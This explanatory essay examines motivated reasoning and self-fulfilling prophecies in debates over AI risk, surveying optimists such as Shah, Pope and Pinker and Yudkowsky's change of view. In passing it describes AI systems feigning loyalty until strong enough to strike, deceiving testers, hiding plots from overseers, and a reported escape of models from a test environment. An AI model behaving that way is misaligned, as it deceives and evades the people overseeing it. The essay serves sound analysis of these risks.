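# Motivated reasoning and self-fulfilling expectations in optimism and pessimism about AI risk

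## What motivated reasoning is, and how a belief can make itself true

Researchers disagree unusually widely about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will be. Some think the chance of a catastrophe is negligible, others think it is close to certain, and many of them have read the same papers. Much of the dispute concerns alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. People often summarize their view as a p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. These numbers are hard to compare because one person may mean extinction by 2050, while another may mean any permanent loss of human control, at any date.

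Four stances are common. The most hopeful is alignment by default, the view that ordinary AI development will produce aligned systems without special effort, partly because a system that ignores its users' wishes makes a poor product. A second group expects failure in practice. They accept that a solution may exist, but doubt that anyone will find and apply it before somebody builds a system too capable to correct. A third group makes the stronger claim that safety is impossible in principle, meaning that no method could guarantee that an AI much more capable than people stays safe, however much time and money researchers had. A fourth group thinks the course of AI development is fixed in advance, so that no person, firm or state can change it, whether it ends well or badly.

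Optimists and pessimists about AI risk tend to suspect each other of believing what suits them. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so that it supports a conclusion one wants to reach while believing oneself objective. A separate worry is that some of these beliefs help bring about what they predict. Either can occur without the other, though people easily confuse them. For example, a forecast can make itself true even if the person making it is perfectly honest.

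### Wanting a conclusion and having to justify it

Psychologists have argued about motivated reasoning for decades, and for a while the sceptics were winning. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that every experiment that seemed to show people believing what suited them could also be explained by their prior beliefs, which might have made the convenient conclusion look more plausible. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the social psychologist Kunda (1990), became the standard reply. It describes a mechanism by which a wish could influence someone's reasoning.

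Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Accuracy goals mostly help. People who expect to justify their judgement to others think harder and fall for several common biases less often. Under a directional goal, Kunda proposed, people search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and sometimes form new beliefs to support it. They don't notice that they would have found different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. For example, a student who wants to believe in her academic future remembers her good marks more readily than her bad ones, and feels that she has considered the evidence.

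However, people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They need a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and when they can't build one, they accept the conclusion they didn't want. Klein and Kunda showed in a 1989 experiment that wishes affect beliefs and that the effect is limited. Subjects saw a man get a perfect score on history questions. Those who expected him as their partner in a trivia game rated him better at history than those who expected to play against him, but even his future opponents rated him above average. The experimenters assigned subjects to the two groups at random, so differences in prior belief can't explain the gap between their ratings.

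The need for a plausible justification should only weakly constrain what people can persuade themselves to believe about AI risk. Nobody has observed the outcome, the arguments are long, and a well-read person can assemble a respectable case for almost any probability. Kunda suspected that wanting to be accurate might sometimes make bias worse, since thinking harder produces more justifications, though in 1990 nobody had seriously tested the idea. *Bayesian or biased?* later reported experiments on political beliefs that gave little support to a related hypothesis, that clever people are better at fooling themselves. People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short measure of analytic thinking, ended up closer to an unbiased benchmark.

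### How strong the effect is

Some of the best controlled evidence comes from economics. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 1,714 participants. In the first, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it leaned left or right. They knew beforehand that if it leaned in one of those directions, they had a one-in-three chance of receiving a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answer did not affect the shock, and accuracy could earn them money, so it made sense to report what they had seen. Later experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money, and two of them used other visual tasks, such as judging whether an array of 100 dots had more red or more blue.

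In the first four experiments, people identified harmless patterns correctly 78.1% of the time and threatening ones 69.8% of the time. This gap of 8.3 percentage points measures wishful thinking. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time, so the threat cut people's advantage over guessing by almost a third. The gap ranged from about 4 points with shocks to about 17 in one of the experiments with money.

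The effect also depended on the conditions. With shocks, it was about 8 points on the hardest patterns and between 2 and 3 on the easier ones, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Raising the bonus for a right answer by a factor of up to 200 mostly did not change the gap, even though people took longer and said they concentrated more. It reduced wishful thinking only where effort could produce better evidence, which happened in the dot task among people who sometimes counted the dots. A possible loss of £5 made participants more anxious than a loss of 10 pence, but not significantly more wishful. When Engelmann and colleagues described the same payments as either losses or gains, they found a gap of about 14 points for losses and a small gap towards pessimism for gains. That may explain the mixed results of earlier laboratory work, most of which offered prizes. One study found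 wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and another found none.

Wishful thinking may also affect beliefs about AI risk, because the evidence is ambiguous, the outcome is frightening, and feedback is slow, which are roughly the conditions that favoured it in the laboratory. But judging a striped patch is very different from forming an opinion over ten years of reading, and Engelmann and colleagues warn that their effect sizes depend heavily on context. The result on loss size also counts against the popular assumption that whoever has the most at stake must be deceiving themselves the most.

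These experiments give more reason to suspect optimists than pessimists, because anxiety pushed people towards comforting beliefs. A pessimist would need another motive, which might be bracing, or expecting the worst to avoid disappointment. People who reported this habit showed somewhat less wishful thinking, although the link was statistically reliable only among participants who had found the instructions easy. Another possible motive is protecting one's identity. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review, concludes that challenging a belief is more likely to trigger motivated reasoning when the belief is central to a person's sense of who they are. That would apply equally to somebody who has spent a career warning about AI and somebody who has spent one building it. The review also lists as an open question how scientists can tell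 whether a given judgement came from motivated reasoning.

### Four readers, one report

A small calculation shows why that question is so hard. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a convenient form in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Let the hypothesis be that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and let the evidence be a laboratory's report that a model deceived its testers. Suppose such a report has a 60% chance of appearing in a world heading for catastrophe and a 20% chance in a safe one. The likelihood ratio is then 3. (All the figures are invented.)

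Ann starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The report triples her odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Ben starts at 50%, or 1 to 1, and the report moves him to 3 to 1, or 75%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 40 to 50 percentage points.

Carl starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, so the report should move him to even odds, or 50%. But his savings are in an AI company, and he finds reasons to call the experiment contrived, gives it a likelihood ratio of 1, and stays at 25%. Dora also starts and stays at 25%, but she helped run the experiment and knows that the instructions practically told the model to deceive, so the result would have appeared in either world.

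| Reader | Probability before | Likelihood ratio used | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| Ben | 50% | 3 | 75% |
| Carl | 25% | 1, because he wants it to be | 25% |
| Dora | 25% | 1, because of what she knows | 25% |

Ann, Carl and Dora now state the same p(doom), while Ben's is noticeably different. Of the four, only Carl has done anything wrong.

Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, argues that in a natural model of belief formation, Carl's bias can't be detected even by watching how his stated beliefs change with the evidence. Using the numbers above, suppose Carl's wish divides the odds of catastrophe by three whenever anyone asks him, including before he has read anything. He will then give 10% before the report and 25% after it, exactly as Ann does. Had the report been reassuring, with a likelihood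 ratio of one third, both would have said about 4%. Ann is what Little calls Carl's "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unbiased person with a different starting point whose stated beliefs match his whatever the evidence. The result also means that showing that someone's opinions fit Bayes' theorem doesn't clear them of wishful thinking.

### Telling bias from honest disagreement

So when two groups disagree widely about AI risk, an observer has to rule out several innocent explanations before blaming motivated reasoning. The groups may have different priors (starting probabilities), like Ann and Ben, or different knowledge, as in Dora's case.

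Selection effects can also produce patterns in a group's beliefs, through who joins, stays or gets a hearing, without distorting anyone's reasoning. Suppose a hundred graduates have honest estimates of the chance of catastrophe, spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Everyone above 50% goes into safety research, and everyone below goes to work on products. The average estimate will be 75% among the safety researchers and 25% among the product staff. A visitor may conclude that each workplace has biased its staff, even though nobody has changed their mind. Deference to peers can produce a similar pattern. A newcomer who knows little does well to adopt the estimate of better informed colleagues. But if twenty people have all adopted the same senior researcher's estimate, their agreement is no more evidence than that one researcher's opinion, and it can look like a party line to outsiders.

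The cleanest way to separate motive from all of these is to vary the motive. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that political scientists now mostly agree on this, but argues that nobody in their field had yet done it cleanly. Engelmann and colleagues could vary the motive because they chose which pattern carried the threat. No one can randomly assign AI shares to researchers and see how their forecasts change, so only weaker tests are available for AI risk.

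One way to test for motivated reasoning is to see whether people's views vary with their stake in the conclusion. Kunda did this in 1987 with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the danger as serious. The comparison with men makes the study persuasive, because they presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine but had nothing to lose. A similar test for AI would check whether researchers' estimates of AI risk fall after they join a company that builds the systems, while the estimates of colleagues with the same training but no such job stay the same. It would matter when the estimates fell, because researchers who have already become less worried are also more likely to take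 the job.

Unequal scrutiny of evidence can also be a sign of motivated reasoning. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one concluding that executions deter crime and the other that they don't. Each side found more fault with the methods of the study it disliked, citing small samples or missing controls. A reader of AI research does the same by dismissing an alarming experiment because its set-up was artificial, then accepting a reassuring one that was just as artificial. But unequal scrutiny doesn't prove motivated reasoning, because someone with good grounds for a belief is entitled to look harder at a result that contradicts it, as a physicist does with a perpetual motion machine. Kunda concedes that prior belief might explain the capital punishment result.

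Statements against interest deserve some extra credence, as they get in law, because people seldom say things that hurt their own interests unless they believe them. An AI executive who warns that her product could kill people is making such a statement, and so is a safety researcher who announces that the danger is smaller than he had thought. But it is often unclear how much the statement hurts the speaker, since a warning about how powerful a product is also advertises it.

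Probably the most useful evidence comes from people who commit in advance to how they will interpret a result. Suppose Carl had written down, before the laboratory ran its test, that deception would be three times as likely in the dangerous world. If he then declares the result meaningless, anyone can see that he has changed the terms. He may have a good reason, as Dora would, but he now owes people an explanation. A determined self-deceiver could also bias the advance estimate, but that is harder to do without knowing the result.

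### Why the accusation is cheap

Most accusations of motivated reasoning in the AI debate come without any test of whether it occurred. Anyone who wants to dismiss developers or safety researchers can easily find a motive. Low estimates of risk protect developers' income, standing and conscience, while high estimates bring safety researchers grants and attention and make their work feel important.

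People in the same group can also have motives that point in opposite directions. A developer who dwells on the danger makes his product sound powerful. Many safety researchers like technology, hope that AI will cure diseases, and would be delighted to discover that it is safe to go ahead. If a motive can be cited to explain whatever a person believes, it doesn't explain why they believe it, and much the same motive could be attributed to climate scientists or experts on nuclear war. The pressures on the two sides may well be unequal, and a fortune in company shares is a good reason to check someone's reasoning for bias, but it can't replace that check.

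Even proof of a motive doesn't refute an argument. Suppose an engineer with a fortune in AI shares argues that present training methods produce obedient systems. Her shares don't affect whether they do, so a critic still has to find a flaw in her argument. Motive matters more when outsiders can't check the reasoning or evidence, for instance when a company asks the public to trust safety tests it has not published, or a researcher offers a p(doom) based on intuition. Listeners then have to rely on the speaker, so it's fair to ask what the speaker stands to gain.

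### Beliefs that change the outcome

The other worry is that a forecast may alter what it forecasts, which could happen even if everyone in the debate reasoned like Ann. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, named the phenomenon and defined it as an initially false belief about a situation that prompts new behaviour which makes the belief true. His main illustration is a parable about a bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. The people who spread the rumour can then cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right.

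Merton could stipulate that the bank in his example was solvent, but nobody can establish in the same way whether a belief about AI starts out false. A slightly wider definition is therefore more practical. A self-fulfilling expectation is a belief about the future that changes behaviour in a way that makes the belief come true, whether or not it was false at the outset. This wider definition makes the causal claim harder to check. Merton checked his by comparing cases. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers on the ground that they broke strikes, and exclusion left many of those workers with little alternative to strikebreaking. In industries where unions let them in, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared, which showed that exclusion had been causing it. With AI, there may be only one history to look at, and so no other case to compare it with.

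An expectation can also be self-defeating, meaning that it changes behaviour in a way that makes it false. Merton calls this the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. For example, an engineer warns that a dam will burst, so the town repairs it and the dam holds. To anyone who doesn't know about the repairs, the warning looks like a false alarm. Hopeful predictions can defeat themselves too. If firms are so confident of safety that they skip the checks, they may have the accident they had ruled out.

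Expectations about AI could affect the outcome in at least four ways. The simplest is that people give up. Merton gives the example of a student who is so sure he will fail an exam that he worries instead of studying, and so fails. Suppose, again with invented figures, that serious safety work would cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 30%. If everyone able to do the work thinks disaster is 99% certain and gives up, the chance stays at 60%. Their belief has doubled the risk, but their estimate is still too high. Beliefs may often be only partly self-fulfilling in this way, moving the outcome towards the prediction without reaching it.

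Expectations can make themselves true in a second way, when people race because they expect others to. Merton describes two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each responds to the other's moves with what it considers defence, both build up their stockpiles, and the expectation of war helps to cause one. Companies or states that expect their rivals to push ahead with AI regardless have a similar reason to hurry, and by hurrying they confirm what their rivals expected of them.

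Expectations also affect who joins or leaves the field. People have little reason to take up safety research if they think AI will be safe anyway, or to stay in it if they think the work cannot succeed. People who fear the technology may refuse to work for the companies that build it, which leaves the decisions there to people who fear it less. Alarm can also draw people in, so the net effect could go either way.

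The fourth channel has no counterpart in Merton, who held that only human affairs respond to predictions. Forecasts of the return of Halley's comet, for example, do not alter its orbit. Language models are an unusual case because developers first train them to predict very large amounts of text, including predictions that AI will deceive and betray its makers. A model might learn to behave as those predictions describe, and researchers have begun to test this possibility experimentally.

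## The researchers who expect AI to turn out safe by default

In 2019 AI Impacts, a small project that studies the future of AI, interviewed four people who thought AI would probably turn out safe without a special effort. Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave were AI safety researchers, and Robin Hanson is an economist. Shah later summarised the conversations in his *Alignment Newsletter*. All four found the traditional arguments for catastrophe unconvincing and thought sudden leaps in AI unlikely. They expected safety to become easier to work on once there were powerful systems to study. They also thought ordinary AI researchers, who mostly ignored the problem at the time, would try to fix it once they saw evidence of it.

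### Faults that engineers fix as they appear

Shah estimated about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without additional work by longtermists (people who try to protect humanity's long-run future). His main reason was that developers will see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI. He also expected AI to stay fairly easy to understand for some time. He thought a system ten times as intelligent as a person would probably still use concepts people could follow, and that people could then use such systems to align anything stranger.

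Shah worried less than most researchers about a race between AI developers. He thought that a developer who goes a little faster gains a little power and adds a little to the risk of extinction, which is a bad trade for everyone. Caution would therefore be each developer's best policy as long as the others were cautious too. He would worry more if a small lead could bring decisive power, or if powerful AI arrived while people still disagreed about whether it was dangerous.

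Much of this depends on progress being gradual. Shah put the chance of doom at 70% if AI leapt ahead suddenly, though he was far less sure of this figure than of his others. If this figure and his 10% estimate of the total risk are both right, the chance of a sudden leap is at most 10/70, or about one in seven. Someone who thought a sudden leap had a 50% chance, but agreed with Shah about everything else, would put the total risk at 35% or more.

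Christiano reached a similar number in another way. He started by presuming that AI would be safe, because if many things could each destroy 10% of the future's expected value, none would be left. He then considered two arguments for doom. A hostile AI could behave well until it was strong enough to strike, and testers couldn't tell this from loyalty. And nobody had defined "doing the right thing" precisely enough for developers to select for it. But disaster would be avoided if the problem turned out not to exist, if a little effort solved it, or if people agreed not to build the dangerous systems. Christiano concluded that AI lowered the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve the loss.

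The opening presumption is weaker than it looks, as readers of Shah's summary pointed out. When dangers come one after another, each takes a share of what is left, so the percentages don't simply add up. Ten dangers that each destroyed 10% of the remaining value would still leave about 35% of the original value, so the world could face quite a few dangers of this size.

### Pope's answer to Yudkowsky

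The four optimists mostly argued from general considerations, such as how technologies usually develop. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, thought optimists too rarely addressed what the pessimists actually said. So he wrote *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023), a claim-by-claim response to a podcast interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the best-known pessimist.

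Some people fear that a future advance in capability will make today's safety methods useless. Pope listed eleven ambitious ways of improving AI that people had already tried, including networks that edit themselves and networks trained to train other networks. Most worked poorly, and he expected the successful ones to be compatible with existing methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more common. The last item on his list had already become a safety technique, Anthropic's Constitutional AI. He still expected problems, but ordinary engineering ones.

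Yudkowsky had also said that the space of possible minds is enormous and that humans occupy a tiny corner of it, so an artificial mind would probably be very alien. Pope replied that the size of the space doesn't matter, because developers can reach only a small part of it. Pope argued that few learning methods work well, that the best of them resemble the brain's in learning mostly from prediction and a little from reward, and that developers train AI mostly on human writing. As evidence that training explores little of the space open to it, Pope cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers by varying only 40.

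The argument about evolution matters most, since Yudkowsky often used it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people don't care much about that goal for its own sake. Training an AI towards one goal might similarly produce a system that pursues a different one. Pope thought people could learn almost nothing about AI from the comparison, because evolution could shape human values only indirectly, through the brain's learning process and rewards. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them value it. By contrast, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its score, acts directly on whatever the network has learned. A network trained on human text will also presumably have a concept of human values.

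Pope applied the same reasoning to ice cream, Yudkowsky's example of a taste that evolution didn't specifically select for. People like ice cream because eating it triggers an inborn reward for sugar and fat, which makes them more likely to eat it again. Without the reward they wouldn't acquire the taste. Pope concluded that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions. He admitted that this isn't easy, since modern systems often learn from reward functions that their creators don't fully understand. A pessimist could fairly reply that this is the whole difficulty, because developers can't withhold rewards from bad behaviour they fail to recognise.

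### "AI is easy to control" and its critics

Later in 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose, another alignment researcher, went further in an essay, *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They began by comparing AI training to raising children. Parents can only influence a child's brain from the outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Developers have much better tools, because they can read and change every number inside a network, choose everything it sees, and reset its memory to repeat an experiment as often as they like.

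Pope and Belrose also argued that training tends to remove secret plots. The parts of a network used for plotting could instead be improving its score, so gradient descent will repurpose them. Finally, they argued that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, so people might stay in control even when AI is very capable.

Critics disputed nearly every step of the argument. They said the comparison with children still depends on evolution, since children may turn out kind largely because evolution gave them social drives, and nobody knows how to write those drives down. They also said that someone can read every number in a network without understanding it. People can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it, so a system that learns more as a brain does might keep one too. And if an AI goes on learning after its release, it is no longer the same system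 that was tested. Belrose replied that developers could include this continued learning in their experiments. She accepted that it makes training less stable, but said the instability would harm capability as well as safety.

The most careful objection was to the argument about generations. That argument works if each generation is truly aligned with the one before. It may fail if people only have safeguards against each generation doing damage, because the AIs could wait until their tasks became too hard for anyone to check. One critic couldn't see how the risk from this step alone could be below 1%. With ten generations and independent failures, keeping the total risk to 1% would require each handover to fail no more than about once in a thousand times.

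Both sides made some concessions. One critic, in the most detailed reply, said that much of the optimism would seem plausible if future AI were trained in basically the same way as current language models, though he found pessimistic accounts of that future plausible too. Another was very optimistic about systems not much smarter than the smartest people, but worried about the ones that come afterwards. Belrose thought her case held for any system whose internal numbers developers adjust directly, not only for language models. The main disagreement was therefore about what kind of AI people would eventually build, which arguments about present models can't settle. A further objection, which didn't dispute the technical case, was that an easy solution only helps if everyone who builds powerful AI uses it.

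### Optimism that rests on doubting AI's abilities

Pope and Belrose could be right even if AI became far more capable than people. Other optimists doubt that it will, and their case has weakened as AI systems have improved. Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably centuries away and that the AI boom at the time resembled earlier booms, which had led to little.

The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known optimist of this kind. In September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that such debates reward clever put-downs and are a poor way to find the truth. He set out his arguments in writing instead, and Alexander (2026) replied with his own open letter.

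Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He regards any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting. Alexander thought the same reasoning would also support false conclusions. He recalled a joke paper from 2017 which argued that no machine could ever be larger than a person because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person. He also cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the differences between AI models' scores on tests as varied as grammar and software engineering.

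Alexander then reviewed Pinker's record. He dated Pinker's doubts about further progress to 2019, when GPT-2 was OpenAI's latest language model. In 2022, when such models still failed at sums like adding one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that making them larger wouldn't fix this. GPT-4 did the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". That last forecast is hard to score because Pinker didn't specify which quantity should have grown. The earlier ones clearly failed, and by the time of the exchange OpenAI was claiming that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

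An opponent made this selection, but Pinker doesn't dispute the general point. According to the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026), relaying a report in *The Decoder*, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and that he hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. The second admission is more awkward for the optimists discussed above, because Shah's forecast depends on developers being careful.

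Pinker replied at length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He noted that the year Alexander and his co-authors had thought most likely in their 2025 forecast, *AI 2027*, was about six weeks away, though he granted that their median dates were later. The extinction in that scenario comes in mid-2030, so it is too early to judge the forecast by its dates.

Pinker's failed forecasts don't refute his other argument, that doomsday stories confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. That could be true however capable AI becomes. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer, has suggested that something like human-level AI may already exist, yet in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* he ranks extinction by AI with an alien landing. Pinker and Alexander were also closer on policy than their tone suggested. Robbins (2026) observed in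 *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that both consider AI dangerous and want it regulated, and that neither wants a ban.

### Whether alignment looks easier than it did

Among alignment researchers, the more hopeful arguments now start from experience with language models. In *Against Doom and Pause AI*, the blogger segyges quotes a post, *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions*, which describes coming to think that aligning current systems of this type was "actually fairly straightforward" and that standard research had a good chance of managing it within ten years. But the same collection includes a warning that systems that keep learning or improve themselves will need constant further work.

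*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* is a short forum post that looks for a good argument behind the recent optimism about alignment. Its author thought that most optimists argued badly. Observing that Anthropic's model Claude is nice and can do some moral philosophy isn't enough to answer the worry that much more training on long tasks might produce a system that ruthlessly pursues its own goals. The author trusted current models mainly because they couldn't seize power if they tried.

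He found the better argument in that weakness. If progress is gradual, the first AI to transform the economy will be the least intelligent one that could do so, and it may be quite stupid in many respects. He read MIRI and its allies as doubting that anyone could build such useful systems without also giving them dangerous abilities. Language models are evidence that people can. People might then use these limited systems for alignment research before more dangerous ones arrive.

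Commenters accepted much of this but denied that it justified much comfort. One noted that models are still bad at long-range planning, but that companies have an enormous incentive to fix this and might do so within two to five years. Another said that most of the risk comes from the far more capable systems built a few years later. A third doubted that AI could help by doing alignment research, because such research had so far helped make AI more capable about as much as it had helped make it safe. The author agreed that his argument weakens as companies rely more on reinforcement learning. He said that using AI for alignment research, and controlling it in the meantime, now looked workable to him, but he explicitly did not conclude that alignment "will be solved by default".

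A commenter who admired MIRI explained the hopeful mood differently. MIRI's researchers had deliberately tried to list everything that could go wrong. Anyone who does this well will list more disasters than happen, so events will tend to look less bad than the list. That would be a reason to feel somewhat relieved about the past few years, but not to expect that the other disasters on the list won't happen.

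By late 2026 the public argument had moved towards caution. *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* (Shapira, 2026), a podcast whose host is a committed pessimist, included a segment called "The End of 'Alignment by Default'". Shapira also listed a debate between Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Gleave, one of AI Impacts' four optimists, on whether current safety techniques are enough.

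### Looking for the motive

The simplest accusation against optimists is that they have money or jobs at stake, and some do. For example, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered their critics in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of Mechanize, their AI company. But Shah was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he gave his 90% estimate, and joined Google DeepMind only afterwards. The job can't have caused the estimate, though the estimate may have made the job easier to accept.

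Working for an AI company doesn't reliably make people optimistic either. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, became more worried during 2026 and called on the industry to slow down, in a passage that *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Noahpinion, 2026) quotes. These statements weigh against a simple link between holding shares and optimism, but they don't show that money has no effect. Perhaps Hubinger and Amodei would be more worried if they worked elsewhere. Testing this would require comparing their estimates from before and after they joined.

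Optimists can have a reputation at stake as well as money. Pinker had expressed scepticism about AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, so changing his mind would have meant publicly retreating from a position he had held for years. But he did retreat from part of it when he admitted underestimating language models, which a purely defensive reasoner would avoid. Optimists inside the safety field have a motive to be pessimistic, since their work matters less if the optimists are right. Shah, for example, spoke against his own interest when he said he agreed with almost everything Hanson had said, since it more or less implied that Shah shouldn't be doing safety research at all.

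Several optimists also said in advance what would change their minds, which Carl, the investor in the earlier example, had failed to do. Christiano said that evidence from more powerful systems could change his, such as an AI that turned on its users without causing a catastrophe. Gleave would worry more if AI became more of an arms race, or if experiments showed that trained systems develop goals of their own. Shah named continued disagreement about the danger once powerful AI existed.

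Some of these conditions now look at least partly met. Amodei's call for a slower pace suggests that developers feel they are racing, and Pinker and Alexander were plainly still disagreeing. It is less clear whether Christiano's condition has been met. Fortune (2026) mentions a report that two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, but breaking the rules of a test isn't necessarily the same as turning on one's developers after a long pretence of loyalty. The researchers worded their conditions loosely and didn't quantify how much each would change their views, but outsiders can still use the conditions to hold them to account.

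In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira (2026) interviewed the commentator Prakash Narayanan. Narayanan expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, but still puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" because he thinks no single AI could outrun a market full of competitors. Shapira asked whether an event far more shocking than those of 2026 could persuade him. Narayanan answered that he already expected much crazier things, and that he completely ruled out the death of all humans. Under Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so no evidence can test his belief. This doesn't prove that he believes what he wants to.

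Some people may be optimistic because of whom they talk to, even if their reasoning isn't distorted. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Richard Hanania says he already knew Pinker and Hanson before he looked into AI risk, and that talking to them changed his views a good deal. Someone who happened to know Yudkowsky might have reached a different view.

Optimists inside the safety community face social pressure towards pessimism, and the discussion of *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* gives a small example. When a commenter warned against complacency, the post's author promptly agreed that nobody should be complacent and that a 50% chance of doom seemed "totally reasonable". He may have believed this all along. But in a community where hopeful people feel they must first prove they are worried, members would express less optimism than they privately hold.

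Outside that community, the pressure is ridicule. In a 2023 statement that Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, Pinker said that people worried about AI extinction shared "a bad epistemic habit" of piling one dubious assumption on another. He has since denied Alexander's charge that he attacked these people personally, or helped others do so, by attributing their fears to being male or living unconventionally.

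### How confidence can undo itself

Optimism like Shah's relies on engineers fixing faults, so it could be self-defeating if it led them to relax. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 4% if developers fix serious faults properly and 40% if they don't. A forecaster who sees a 90% chance of proper fixes puts the total risk at 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 8%. If developers read this forecast and cut their spending on safety until the chance of proper fixes falls to 50%, the risk rises to 22%. Publishing the forecast would then have nearly tripled the risk, even though the forecast was sound when it was made.

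Shah's position contains an answer to this. His forecast already assumes that developers will fix the faults they see, whatever anyone has predicted, because a company has to repair a product that misbehaves. His estimate also assumes that longtermists do nothing extra, so a longtermist who reads it and decides against safety work doesn't make it wrong. It would be wrong only if ordinary developers became less careful too, or if a fault stayed hidden until it was too late to repair.

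The events of 2026 give this answer some support. Fortune reports that after the reported escape, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Shah had predicted roughly this reaction, in which concern inside the industry follows evidence of a problem. However, the employees' letter doesn't fix the problem, and Pinker's surprise at the companies' recklessness suggests that some people had relaxed before they had much reason to.

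Complacency can also spread when readers apply a good argument to AI systems it doesn't cover. A critic of *AI is easy to control* warned that some developers were building AI on quite different principles from language models, yet were reading the essay as proof that their own work was practically free of risk. He asked for a clear statement of which systems the essay covered.

Alarm can have the same effect. Hanson told AI Impacts that AI safety had acquired thousands of "fans" who would turn researchers' careful views into confident predictions of doom. He expected the public to learn to ignore the subject when those predictions didn't come true on time. He thought that roughly a hundred people should keep watching the problem, and that most of the effort should wait until there was an actual design to work on.

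## Yudkowsky, MIRI and the expectation of failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky began as an extreme optimist about AI. According to the magazine Arc, he skipped high school and college to work on creating superintelligence, machines far more intelligent than people. In 2000 he and two others founded the institute that later became MIRI to build such a machine as soon as possible. He assumed it would be good because it would be intelligent. By 2022 he expected superintelligence to kill everyone, and he doubted anyone would prevent it.

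### From hurrying to stopping

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several essays he wrote in 2008 about his early mistakes, Yudkowsky reconstructed an argument that had convinced him in 1997. Life either has a meaning or it doesn't. If it has none, no action is better than any other, so this possibility can't count against any plan. If it has one, philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so the best plan is to build a machine clever enough to find it. His answer to anyone who feared that the machine would wipe out humanity was that either this was the right thing to do or nothing was right, in which case nobody had grounds to object.

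The worst of the argument's several flaws is probably the assumption that any mind which worked out what was right would feel bound to do it. Yudkowsky was good at finding flaws in arguments he disliked, and he later thought he would have found this one if he had looked as hard at his own argument. He called the mistake motivated scepticism, in which people ask whether they are allowed to believe a conclusion they like, but whether they are forced to believe one they dislike. This is very close to what Kunda called a directional goal.

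Yudkowsky saw that AI might be dangerous some time before he changed his plans. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described how to design a benevolent AI, but he still meant to press ahead. He only decided to stop in late 2002, after six years of failing to update his beliefs, as he recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. One reason for the delay was that people in the field respected those who had code or a company, and a researcher who admitted to not being ready to write code lost a lot of status. He had also never really felt that the future could be lost, much as a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt never really feels that he could die.

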